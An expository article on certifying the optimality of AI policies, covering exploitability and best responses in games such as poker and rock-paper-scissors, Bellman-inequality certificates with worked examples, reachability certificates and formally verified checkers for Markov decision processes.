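# Certifying that an AI policy is optimal when the checker tests only a substitute for the best response

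## What it means to certify that a policy is optimal

A certificate of optimality is evidence, supplied with an AI policy, that lets a person or program work out how much better any alternative could do. The subject combines reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, with game theory, which supplies most of the vocabulary. Developers usually judge a policy by running it on a set of tasks or against a set of rivals and reporting the score. A good score doesn't show whether another policy would have done better under the same conditions, or whether an untested opponent could beat it. A certificate answers one of these questions to within a stated margin.

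A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation an agent can observe. It may be a table with one row per situation, or a neural network that computes the row when needed. The environment is everything else that determines what happens, including the rules, chance events, any machinery, and the rewards. If another player also acts in the environment, that player is the opponent and has its own policy. The value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns in a given environment or against a given opponent. This is an average over a very large number of plays, so a policy with a high value can still lose a single game.

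Agents often see only part of what is going on. A poker player does not know the other player's cards, so many deals look the same to him. Game theorists group these indistinguishable states into one information state, or information set. Johanson (2013) points out in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that a policy can depend only on the information state, because a player cannot act on what he does not know. This restriction matters a good deal when a checker calculates what the best alternative would earn.

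### Best against one opponent, or safe against all

"Optimal" can mean two things. It can mean that a policy is a best response, which earns as much as possible against a fixed opponent or in a fixed environment. It can also mean that no opponent can exploit the policy, however much that opponent knows about it.

Write V(π, μ) for the value that policy π earns against μ, where μ is the opponent or the environment. The best-response claim concerns the suboptimality gap:

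gap(π, μ) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, μ) ] − V(π, μ)

Here π′ ranges over every policy the agent could have used instead. A gap of zero means that π is a best response to μ. The formula is the same whether μ is a person, a program or a machine. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) rely on this in *Approximate Exploitability* when they observe that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent environment.

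The unexploitability claim holds π fixed and lets the opponent vary. It is cleanest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. Every finite game of this kind has a value, v*, which is the most that a player in a given seat can guarantee on average whatever the opponent does. Exploitability is the shortfall from that figure against the worst opponent:

exploitability(π) = v* − [ min over μ of V(π, μ) ]

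The opponent that attains the minimum is a best response to π. So a checker looks for a better replacement for π to find the gap, and for the most damaging opponent to find the exploitability.

The term v* is needed because a game can favour one player. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) calculates that correct play is worth about 0.67 to the player who moves first, so a second player who loses that much per game, on average, to a perfect opponent has made no mistake.

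A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. In two-player zero-sum games, a policy has zero exploitability exactly when it belongs to an equilibrium, so certifying that a pair of policies is an equilibrium means certifying that each is a best response to the other.

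Computing v* is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy, but Timbers and colleagues set out algebra that avoids the need for it. They add the exploitabilities of a pair of policies, one for each seat. Because the game is zero-sum, the two seats' values cancel, leaving the sum of what a best responder would win in each seat. Researchers call this sum NashConv. Many divide it by the number of players and report the average as exploitability. Fan and Farina (2026), who use the average in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, note that an average of ε among n players still allows one player to gain as much as nε.

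### A worked example

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, v* is 0 because the game is symmetric. Suppose the policy under test plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

Against a uniform opponent, who plays each action a third of the time, every action wins, loses and draws equally often. The policy therefore earns 0, as any other policy would, and the gap is 0. The claim that the policy is a best response to this opponent is true but carries almost no information, because always playing rock is also a best response.

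An opponent who always plays paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. One who always plays rock wins 30% and loses 30%, for an average of 0. One who always plays scissors wins 30% and loses 40%, for an average loss of 0.1. The policy does worst against paper, so its exploitability is 0.1.

If a checker tries only rock and scissors, the results are 0 and −0.1, so the policy loses to neither and the checker finds no weakness. A million more rounds with rock would make the estimate of 0 more precise but would reveal nothing about paper. This failure to find the best alternative is search error. Sampling error is the uncertainty from estimating a quantity with a finite number of trials, and it shrinks as more trials are run. Narrow error bars in a test report show only that sampling error is small.

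A policy can be unexploitable without being a best response to a particular opponent, and neither property implies the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy is unexploitable, but it earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Paper would earn 1, so the uniform policy's gap against that opponent is 1. Paper is the best response to rock, but it loses every game to scissors. Rudolph and colleagues remark that every deterministic policy in rock-paper-scissors is maximally exploitable, which is why learning methods that cannot express a randomized policy are bound to fail in such games.

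Confusing the two claims has practical consequences. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents in games of hidden information, warns that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. One reason to measure exploitability, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), is that tests against fixed baselines can reward brittle agents, which profit from the quirks of those opponents and remain open to attack by others. A developer may need only the best-response claim if the policy will run in a fixed environment, but needs the claim of low exploitability if the policy will face people with a reason to study it.

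Exploitability also differs from skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play can defeat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because both lose to their worst-case opponent, but the first is much better at chess. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find that opponent.

### Refutation needs one example, proof needs all of them

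A single better alternative refutes a claim of optimality. If a checker finds some π′ that earns 0.1 more than π against the same opponent, the gap is at least 0.1. If it finds an opponent who wins 0.1 a game more than the game's value allows, the exploitability is at least 0.1. Each alternative tried gives only a lower bound. A certificate needs an upper bound on the gap or the exploitability, which must hold for every alternative, including those nobody has tried. Failure to find a better policy does not provide that bound. When Holeček and Lisý (2026) test policies with trained attackers in *NashDreamer*, they attribute an attacker scoring lower than the policy it replaced to an inadequate search, and do not conclude that the tested policies are safe.

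Computer poker shows how far apart the two kinds of bound can be. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reports the exact exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs played two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, and results are measured in milliblinds, thousandths of the larger compulsory bet. For scale, a program that folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds a game, and a strong professional aims to win 50. The top-ranked entrant, Rockhopper, won only about 3 a game from a program named Hyperborean.IRO and about 9 from another named PULPO. The exploitability of Hyperborean.IRO was actually 135, and that of PULPO was 399, so in both cases Rockhopper won roughly a forty-fifth of what a best response would have won. Rockhopper itself was exploitable for 300, more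 than twice as much as the Hyperborean program it had beaten, so the match results were also a poor guide to which program was less exploitable.

A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim, provided its stated assumptions hold. The checker who tries only rock and scissors, and accepts the policy if neither wins, is using an unsound check. Trying paper as well makes the check sound, because an opponent who mixes the three actions earns a weighted average of their results, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Three trials, with the payoffs calculated exactly, therefore cover infinitely many opponents. Nearly all the work on certificates consists of finding a similar argument, so that a manageable calculation covers alternatives that nobody examines one by one.

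Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that rejects every policy is sound. So is one that certifies every rock-paper-scissors policy as exploitable for at most 1 a game, since no opponent can win more than that. This bound is correct but gives no information about the particular policy. A useful certificate must also be tight, with a bound close enough to the policy's true exploitability that good policies pass and bad ones fail.

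A certificate also holds only under its assumptions. The checker must use the rules of the real game and examine the policy that will actually play. Holeček and Lisý address both requirements. They train a policy partly inside a learned model of the game, but they measure its exploitability on the true game. They query the trained network at every information state, record its outputs in a table, and compute the best response to that table. Their figures are exact for the table, and the only remaining approximation is the network's numerical output at each entry.

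### Calculating the best response exactly

The most direct way to certify a policy is to compute the best response itself. The lower and upper bounds then coincide, because the checker has both the most damaging opponent and a proof that no other opponent does more damage. Trying every deterministic opponent works in rock-paper-scissors but is infeasible in larger games. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* counts 288 information sets in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The game has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies.

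A calculation that works backwards through the game avoids the enumeration. Johanson and colleagues describe the standard version:

1. Fix the policy under test. Its choices now behave like rolls of loaded dice with known probabilities.
2. For each state of the game, multiply together the probabilities of the chance events and of the tested policy's actions on the way there. The product is the state's reach probability.
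3. At each possible ending, multiply the payoff by the reach probability.
4. Move back towards the start. Where chance or the tested policy acts, add up the branches. Where the responder acts, take each available action, add up its weighted results over all the states in the information state, and keep the action with the largest total.
5. The number that arrives at the start of the game is the value of the best response, and the actions kept along the way are the best response.

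The best-response calculation is exact as long as players remember what they have seen. The responder's choice at one information state then doesn't affect what it can earn at another, so choosing the best action at each state, working backwards from the end, gives the best overall policy.

Rock-paper-scissors fits the scheme if the tested policy moves first and hides its choice. The responder then has one information state containing three states, with reach probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Paper has the largest weighted total, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A program that instead chose the best action at each state separately would answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, and would report winnings of 1 a game. That figure is a valid upper bound, but it is ten times too high because the responder cannot see the tested policy's choice. Timbers and colleagues design their search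 so that the responder chooses by information state and not by the true history of the game.

The plain backward calculation visits every state once. Johanson and colleagues put limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so the calculation would take ten years at three billion states a second. They reduced this to 76 processor-days, or a little over a day on 72 processors, without any approximation. Most of the reduction came from walking through only the public events (the bets and the shared cards) and handling all the private hands at each point together. A player cannot see the other's cards, so his probabilities of reaching a given point are the same whichever hand the other holds. The program can therefore look them up once and reuse them for up to 1,326 hands. The rest of the reduction came from faster scoring at the end of a hand and from merging deals that differ only by an exchange of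 suits.

Bowling and colleagues used this technique to certify the largest result of its kind. Their strategy for limit hold'em, a game with 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds a game. They had set the threshold at 1 by imagining someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. If the exploitability were exactly at the threshold, such a player would still have about a one in twenty chance of being behind at the end. The same computation bounds the value of the game to the dealer. The strategy earns 87.7 milliblinds a game as dealer against its worst opponent, which is a lower bound, and a best responder earns 89.7 as dealer against the strategy, which is an upper bound. The search for the strategy took 900 core-years, while a check by the 2011 method took 76 processor-days. Certificates are attractive because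 proving a policy good can take far less computation than finding it.

Exact checking has recently become routine for games of moderate size. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that does it for five games too large for OpenSpiel, the standard research library, to check exactly. The games are Liar's Dice, in which two players bid on dice they can only partly see; Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe; Dark Hex, a connection game played on a 3-by-3 board with the opponent's moves hidden; and "abrupt" versions of the last two, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

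| Game | Game states | Information states | Seconds per best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two dice each, five faces) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 |

On the same machine, with 256 gigabytes of memory, OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five. On a smaller Liar's Dice, with four faces to each die, it did finish, in 527 seconds against 0.45. (The counts depend somewhat on who is counting: Fan and Farina list the five-faced game at 52.4 million information states.)

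The new program is efficient because it uses the sequence form, which represents policies about a thousand times more compactly than the game tree. For each action, the sequence form stores the product of the probabilities of the player's own choices up to and including that action. If x is the resulting list of numbers for the responder and y is the list for the tested policy, the responder's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the game's payoffs weighted by the probabilities of chance events. Once y is fixed, Ay is a list of weights, and the responder must choose the x that maximizes the weighted sum. The backward pass finds this x in time proportional to the number of information states. Computing Ay is the slow part because it depends on the play of the whole game, and the program generates the entries of A as needed to avoid storing the matrix. A full exploitability calculation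 takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, which is fast enough that Rudolph and colleagues could compare learning algorithms by exact exploitability over 7,000 training runs.

Exploitability still cannot be calculated exactly for the largest games people play, such as no-limit poker. By Fan and Farina's criterion, exact calculation is feasible while the information states fit in memory and a program can traverse the whole game. The first condition is already hard to meet in limit hold'em. Johanson calculates that storing a policy for it takes 33 terabytes, at one byte per action and with equivalent deals merged. No-limit hold'em, in which a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to everything he has, meets neither condition. Each bet changes which later bets are legal, so the betting sequences multiply from round to round, and Johanson had to count them without enumerating them.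 Timbers and colleagues put the two-player game at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is 10¹⁵² times the size of the largest game in the table and too large a gap for faster processors to close.

Researchers who work at that scale go back to playing matches. Fan and Farina's own no-limit program played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won by an average of 33 milliblinds per hand, plus or minus 19. Strictly speaking, this result is evidence about Slumbot, which at least one opponent appears able to beat. It doesn't put an upper bound on how much a best response would win from Fan and Farina's program. Training an attacker could raise the lower bound on that amount, but an upper bound would require an argument that covers every possible response, perhaps based on examining only part of the game.

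## Proving a bound on the best achievable value

A checker that knows the rules of an environment completely can prove an upper bound on what any policy would earn, without finding the best policy. The checker receives a list of numbers, one for each state, and confirms that they satisfy a simple inequality. The list can come from the policy's developer or from a program that the checker has no reason to trust, because a list that understates the best achievable value always violates the inequality in at least one state.

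### The Bellman optimality equation

The usual model of a known environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, and the number of steps, which may be infinite. "Markov" means the next-state probabilities depend only on the agent's present state and action, not on how it got there.

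The agent in an MDP also sees the full state, while a poker player can't see the opponents' cards. If a checker treats a card game as an MDP whose states include the hidden cards, the bound covers responders who can see them. It is therefore valid but may be far too high, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

If a task never ends, the total reward may be infinite, so researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

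Let V\*(s) be the most that any policy can earn from state s. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V\*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The equation holds because the best plan is the best first action followed by the best plan from wherever it leads. The backward calculation for poker used the same fact, but it could start from the end of the game. An endless task has no last step to start from, so the unknown values appear on both sides of the equation.

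With discounting, the equation has exactly one solution. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, proved this in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of an argument. Applying the right-hand side to two lists of values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size. Two solutions would come out unchanged, so the difference between them must be zero. Once the optimal values are known, any policy that picks a maximizing action in every state is optimal.

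### Replacing the equation with an inequality

Finding V\* can be expensive, and a list of values that only nearly satisfies the equation needs careful handling. A certificate avoids both difficulties by asking for less. Suppose someone supplies a function W, and the checker confirms that

W(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E W(s′) for every state s and every action a.

Then W(s) is at least V\*(s) in every state. To see why, take any policy at all and start it in state s₀. The inequality holds whichever action the policy picks, so it also holds on average:

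W(s₀) ≥ E[ r₀ + γ W(s₁) ]

The same inequality applies to W(s₁), then to W(s₂), and so on. After n steps:

W(s₀) ≥ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ ] + γⁿ E[ W(sₙ) ]

There are finitely many states, so W(sₙ) is bounded, and the last term goes to zero as γⁿ does. The remaining terms converge to the policy's value, so W(s₀) is at least that value. This holds for any policy, including the best one.

The proof covers every policy, including those that randomize or depend on the full history, without searching through them. An MDP with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, but the checker tests only 400 inequalities.

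To turn the bound into a certificate of near-optimality, the checker subtracts the tested policy's value from it. If V^π(s) is that value from state s, the suboptimality gap from s is at most W(s) − V^π(s). V^π is easier to calculate than V\* because fixing the policy removes the maximum from the equation, leaving a system of linear equations. A lower bound on V^π also works. In problems where the agent minimizes a cost, the same argument holds with the inequality reversed, and *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) states it in that form.

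### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B. In B, the only action gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent in B.

The optimal value of B is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. From A, going earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, and staying forever earns 10, so the optimal value of A is 18. Suppose the checker does not know these optimal values and receives the claim W(A) = 19 and W(B) = 21. It must test three inequalities.

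| State and action | Reward + 0.9 × W(next state) | W(state) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1 | 19 | 0.9 |
| A, go | 0 + 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 | 19 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 + 0.9 × 21 = 20.9 | 21 | 0.1 |

All three hold, so no policy earns more than 19 from A. The checker then calculates that the policy "go" earns 18 and concludes that it is within 1 of optimal. The true gap is 0, because 18 is the best possible value, but the checker has not proved that. The same W shows that "stay", which earns 10, is within 9 of optimal; its true gap is 8.

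If the claim had been W = (17, 20), the test of "go" in A would have failed, because going yields 0.9 × 20 = 18, which exceeds 17. The claim W = (19, 25) also fails, although both numbers are above the true optimum. Because the figure for B is loose, going from A appears to be worth up to 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, more than the 19 claimed for A. The check is therefore sound, but it can reject a correct upper bound, and the supplier can try again with a better one.

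### The linear program behind the certificate

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that V\* is the smallest function that passes the test. The tightest bound the certificate can give is therefore V\* itself. One way to find V\* is to minimize the average of W over the starting states while keeping every inequality true. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity minimized and the constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve it.

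Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. In this case the partner's unknowns are the visit counts d(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The counts must balance: the visits to a state equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from other states and from itself. Subject to that, the partner maximizes the total of d(s, a) × r(s, a), which is the value of the policy that produces those visits. (Guo and Laurière call the program in visit counts the primal and the one in values the dual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the names the other way round.)

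In the example, "go" from A produces one visit to A and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to B. The total is 10, which matches the general formula 1 ÷ (1 − γ) in *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The reward is 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18, as before.

Any W that passes the test gives an upper bound on the best value, and any balanced set of visit counts gives a lower bound. Guo and Laurière prove that the distance between the two bounds is exactly the slack, the amount by which each inequality holds with room to spare, added up over the visits. They treat tasks with a last step, but the same cancellation works with discounting:

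W(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = sum over s and a of d(s, a) × slack(s, a)

For "go" this is 1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1, which matches 19 − 18. For "stay" it is 10 × 0.9 = 9, which matches 19 − 10.

The inequality must hold in every state, but the identity shows that slack adds to the bound only in states the tested policy visits, and only for the actions it takes there. W can be loose elsewhere without affecting the bound, as long as this doesn't break an inequality in a neighbouring state, as it did with (19, 25). The bound is zero exactly when the slack is zero for every action the policy takes in the states it visits.

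Duality also guarantees that a perfect certificate exists for every policy. The best upper bound equals the best lower bound, so choosing W = V\* is enough to prove that an optimal policy is optimal, or that a policy 3 below the optimum is exactly 3 below it. However, finding a W that certifies a good policy may be as hard as solving the whole problem.

Developers usually train a policy by adjusting the parameters of a network, which offers no such guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the problem is not convex in those parameters, although it is linear in the visit counts. Training can stall at a policy that no small adjustment improves. The bound from W doesn't depend on how anyone found the policy, so a large remaining gap can mean that training stopped too early or that W is loose.

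### False solutions without discounting

The proof relied on discounting to make the leftover term γⁿ E[W(sₙ)] disappear. Many questions about safety and reliability have no natural discount. For example, an engineer may ask for the probability that a network file transfer eventually succeeds, where a success on the hundredth attempt counts as much as one on the first. Computer scientists call this a reachability problem, where the goal is to find the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a set of target states.

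The corresponding equation sets the probability to 1 in the target states. In every other state, the probability equals the average probability of the state's successors under the best action. If a state outside the target has only one action, and that action leads back to the same state, its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. The true probability of reaching the target from that state is 0, but a solver that returned 0.5 or 1 would still satisfy the equation.

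The upper bound survives this problem. Repeating the earlier proof without a discount gives, for any x between 0 and 1 that passes the test:

x(s₀) ≥ probability of reaching the target within n steps + leftover

The leftover is the average of x over the runs that have not yet arrived. It cannot be negative, so the checker can drop it, and x(s₀) is an upper bound for every n.

For a lower bound the inequality is reversed, so x(s₀) is at most the sum of the two terms and the checker can't drop the leftover. In the looping state with x = 1, the probability of arrival is always 0 and the leftover is always 1, so the numbers pass the test even though the claim is false. A lower bound therefore also needs evidence that the leftover shrinks to zero.

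In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion through the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about order-preserving functions. The theorem implies that the equation has a smallest and a largest solution, and that inequalities of this kind can give upper bounds on the smallest and lower bounds on the largest. The true reachability probabilities are the smallest solution, so these inequalities alone give only upper bounds on them.

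The extra evidence is a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. A finite rank is an upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach the target with the luckiest outcomes. For each state outside the target with a finite rank, the checker confirms that the rank is at least one more than that of some possible successor. It also confirms that every state with a claimed probability above 0 has a finite rank. The looping state fails because no finite number is at least one more than itself.

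For the lowest probability over all policies, the successor must exist for every action, so that no choice of actions can avoid the target with certainty. The highest probability is harder to bound. Suppose a state has two actions: "wait" returns to the same state, and "try" reaches the target half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The best achievable probability is 0.5, but a false claim of 1 also satisfies the equation, because "wait" leads back to a state with the same claimed value. A ranking that can use any action would not rule out this claim, because the target is one step away through "try".

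Chatterjee and colleagues close this loophole by computing the ranks only along actions whose average value over successors is at least the value claimed for the state. Under the claim of 1, "try" yields only 0.5 and doesn't qualify. That leaves "wait", which makes no progress, so the checker rejects the claim. Under the claim of 0.5, both actions qualify, "try" gives the state a rank of 1, and the checker accepts the claim. Alternatively, the certificate can include a policy that achieves the value, which a developer certifying a particular policy already has, and the checker ranks the states under that policy alone.

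An optimality certificate for a reachability task contains two kinds of evidence. Plain values give an upper bound on what the best policy could achieve, and values with a ranking give a lower bound on what the tested policy achieves.

The evidence requirements partly reverse for expected rewards collected on the way to a target, under the common convention that a run that never arrives has infinite reward. If a state gives a reward of 1 per step and each step has a one-half chance of reaching the target, its equation is x = 1 + x/2. The correct value is 2, but infinity is also a solution. Lower bounds therefore need evidence that any infinite value is correct, and upper bounds need evidence of progress towards the target.

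| Quantity | Evidence for an upper bound | Evidence for a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of reaching the target | Values only | Values, and ranks over all actions |
| Highest probability of reaching the target | Values only | Values, and ranks over actions that support them |
| Lowest expected reward | Values, and ranks over actions that support them | Values, and ranks showing that infinite values are real |
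| Highest expected reward | Values, and ranks over all actions | Values, and ranks showing that infinite values are real |

The certificate for each bound in the table has one value and at most one rank per state, and the checker tests each state against only its immediate successors.

### Checking the answer instead of the solver

A program that returns such evidence along with its answer is a certifying algorithm. Its user has to trust only the program that checks the evidence, which can be much smaller than the one that produced it. This is useful for MDPs because their solvers can return wrong answers. Schäffeler (2025), in a dissertation also titled *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, sorts the solvers' failures into ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in outside software such as commercial linear-programming solvers. Value iteration,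 a standard method that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, is unsound for these undiscounted problems. Sound value iteration, one of the methods designed to replace it, had an error in its published pseudocode that shows up on only one instance of the field's standard benchmark.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, so the bounds hold if the checks pass. They then used Isabelle to generate an executable checker from the verified definitions. They also proved completeness on paper, meaning that a valid certificate exists for every correct bound. One part of that argument, about reaching a target with certainty, does not yet have a machine-checked proof, but a gap there could not make the checker accept a false bound.

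To produce the certificates, they modified Storm, an established program for analysing MDPs. They required upper and lower bounds that differ by at most one part in a million in each state, and allowed 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Most of the problems (366) came from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a collection that researchers use to compare such programs. The rest were models with the troublesome kind of loop, which the collection lacks. The paper reports results for 447 problems, though its two subtotals add to 437.

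The conference version of the paper, *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), gives the counts for each method:

| Method | Valid certificates | Invalid certificates | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with exact fractions | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, smoothing (weight 0.9) | 340 | 35 | 72 |
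| Interval iteration, both (weight 0.05) | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Interval iteration approaches the answer from above and below, and in exact arithmetic every step would give a valid certificate. But it runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and with normal rounding more than half of its results failed the test. Most of these failures probably came from rounding. The failed results may still have been accurate, because a value can be correct to many digits and still violate an inequality by a tiny amount.

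Two repairs to interval iteration helped. Safe rounding rounds down when the program approaches the true value from below and up when it approaches from above. Smoothing moves each value only part of the way towards its new figure, so successive values keep a margin larger than the rounding error. Between them, exact policy iteration and the version of interval iteration with both repairs certified 396 of the 447 problems.

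Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as only solving the problem with exact policy iteration, and between 1.5 and 4 times as long with interval iteration. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the time of exact policy iteration and pushed some more problems past the time or memory limits. The checker took a few seconds on MDPs with 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds on those with a million. Much of that time was spent reading the files. Producing certificates usually ran out of time above ten million states, so it limited problem size more than checking did.

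The main alternative is to verify the solver itself. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz did this for four standard methods on discounted problems and corrected a mistake in a textbook proof along the way. Their programs can handle problems with millions of transitions, but exact arithmetic makes them slow. They found that a fast, unverified solver could do nearly all the iterations, with the verified program doing the last one. The result then depends on the final verified step, much as it does with a certificate.

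### What the checker still trusts

A verified checker proves a statement about the MDP it receives. If the probabilities or rewards in that MDP differ from those of the real environment, the bound may be wrong for that environment even though the proof is correct. Software can also introduce a simpler mistake when it translates a description of a system into a list of states. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify that translation, or the code that writes and reads the certificate files, so the checker's verdict could be correct for a model that differs from the intended one.

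Their checker uses exact fractions throughout, so rounding cannot make it accept a false inequality, but the fractions can become very long. Schäffeler describes an alternative that keeps fast floating-point arithmetic but controls the direction of rounding so that every error makes the bound more conservative.

Finally, trusting the checker's code means trusting Isabelle's core program, the tool that turns verified definitions into executable code, the compiler, and the machine that runs the result. It also means trusting that the theorem's definitions capture what the user had in mind, which no proof assistant can confirm. Earlier formal proofs used a convenient formula as the definition of a policy's value. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz instead defined the value as the average total reward over random sequences of states and actions, which is closer to what a reader would expect, and then proved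 that the formula agrees with this definition.

### Why listing every state fails

The inequality for W does not involve the tested policy, so a neural network poses no special difficulty in a small environment. The checker can turn the network into a table, as Holeček and Lisý did, and calculate the table's value. Large environments are harder because they have so many states. If an agent's state is a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹²⁰. Most of them may never occur, but the checker must prove that before it can skip them. If the state includes a continuous quantity such as speed, there are infinitely many states.

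In a factored MDP, several variables describe the state, and each depends on only a few others, so a short description can represent a very large number of states. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified a method for such problems. It uses an ordinary solver for its linear programs and a verified checker for the solver's answers. Schäffeler reports that it handles larger systems than the earlier programs, which list every state. The method needs an environment with this structure, and someone has to write the structure down.

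Another possibility is to represent W with a second neural network and prove the inequality for whole regions of states at once. Safety researchers have tried something similar. They show that a controlled system stays out of danger or settles down by using functions that satisfy an inequality in every state, and they have recently trained networks to serve as those functions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, conclude that this shifts the burden of proof to the second network, which must itself be verified. Even the simpler problem of checking whether a network ever picks a forbidden action within a given region of inputs is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Faster methods compute conservative bounds on the network's output, but these can be too loose to settle the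 question. Proving the inequality for W is harder still because the proof must also cover the environment's response to every action.

Testing the inequality only in the states that the policy visits can certify a suboptimal policy, as the two-state example shows. Suppose the tested policy is "stay" and the claim is W(A) = 10 and W(B) = 11. In A, staying gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and going gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so both inequalities hold. The policy earns 10, equal to W(A), and never leaves A. A checker that tested only A would certify it as exactly optimal, although it earns 8 less than "go". The inequality fails only in B, where the right-hand side is 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9, more than the claimed 11, so the checker could not find the violation by watching the policy run.

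## Why a small Bellman error can hide a poor policy

When there are too many states to test an inequality in each one, checkers often measure the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when estimated values are used in it. They sample some states, average the size of the error, and accept the policy if the average is small. This check can accept a poor policy because the average may be small even if the error in one important state is large, and the sample may not include that state.

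### The bound when every state passes

Suppose first that the checker does look at every state and finds no error larger than e. Let V be the list of estimated values, and let TV be the list that results from putting V into the right-hand side of the optimality equation. The error in state s is then V(s) − TV(s). Let D be the largest difference between V and the optimal values V\*. Applying T shrinks the largest difference between two lists to at most γ times its size and leaves V\* unchanged, so TV is within γD of V\*. V is within e of TV, and therefore:

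D ≤ e + γD, which gives D ≤ e ÷ (1 − γ)

In each state, the greedy policy for V takes the action that looks best according to V. V also satisfies this policy's Bellman equation to within e, so by the same argument V is within e ÷ (1 − γ) of the policy's true value. At worst, V overstates the greedy policy's value and understates the optimal value by that amount each, so the suboptimality gap is at most 2e ÷ (1 − γ).

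A checker can turn this result into an inequality certificate by adding e ÷ (1 − γ) to every estimate, because the raised estimates pass the test in every state.

Because of the division by 1 − γ, a small Bellman error can accompany a large error in the value estimate. A state whose only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state has a true value of 0. If γ = 0.99 and the estimate is 10, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the Bellman error is only 0.1 although the estimate is wrong by 10.

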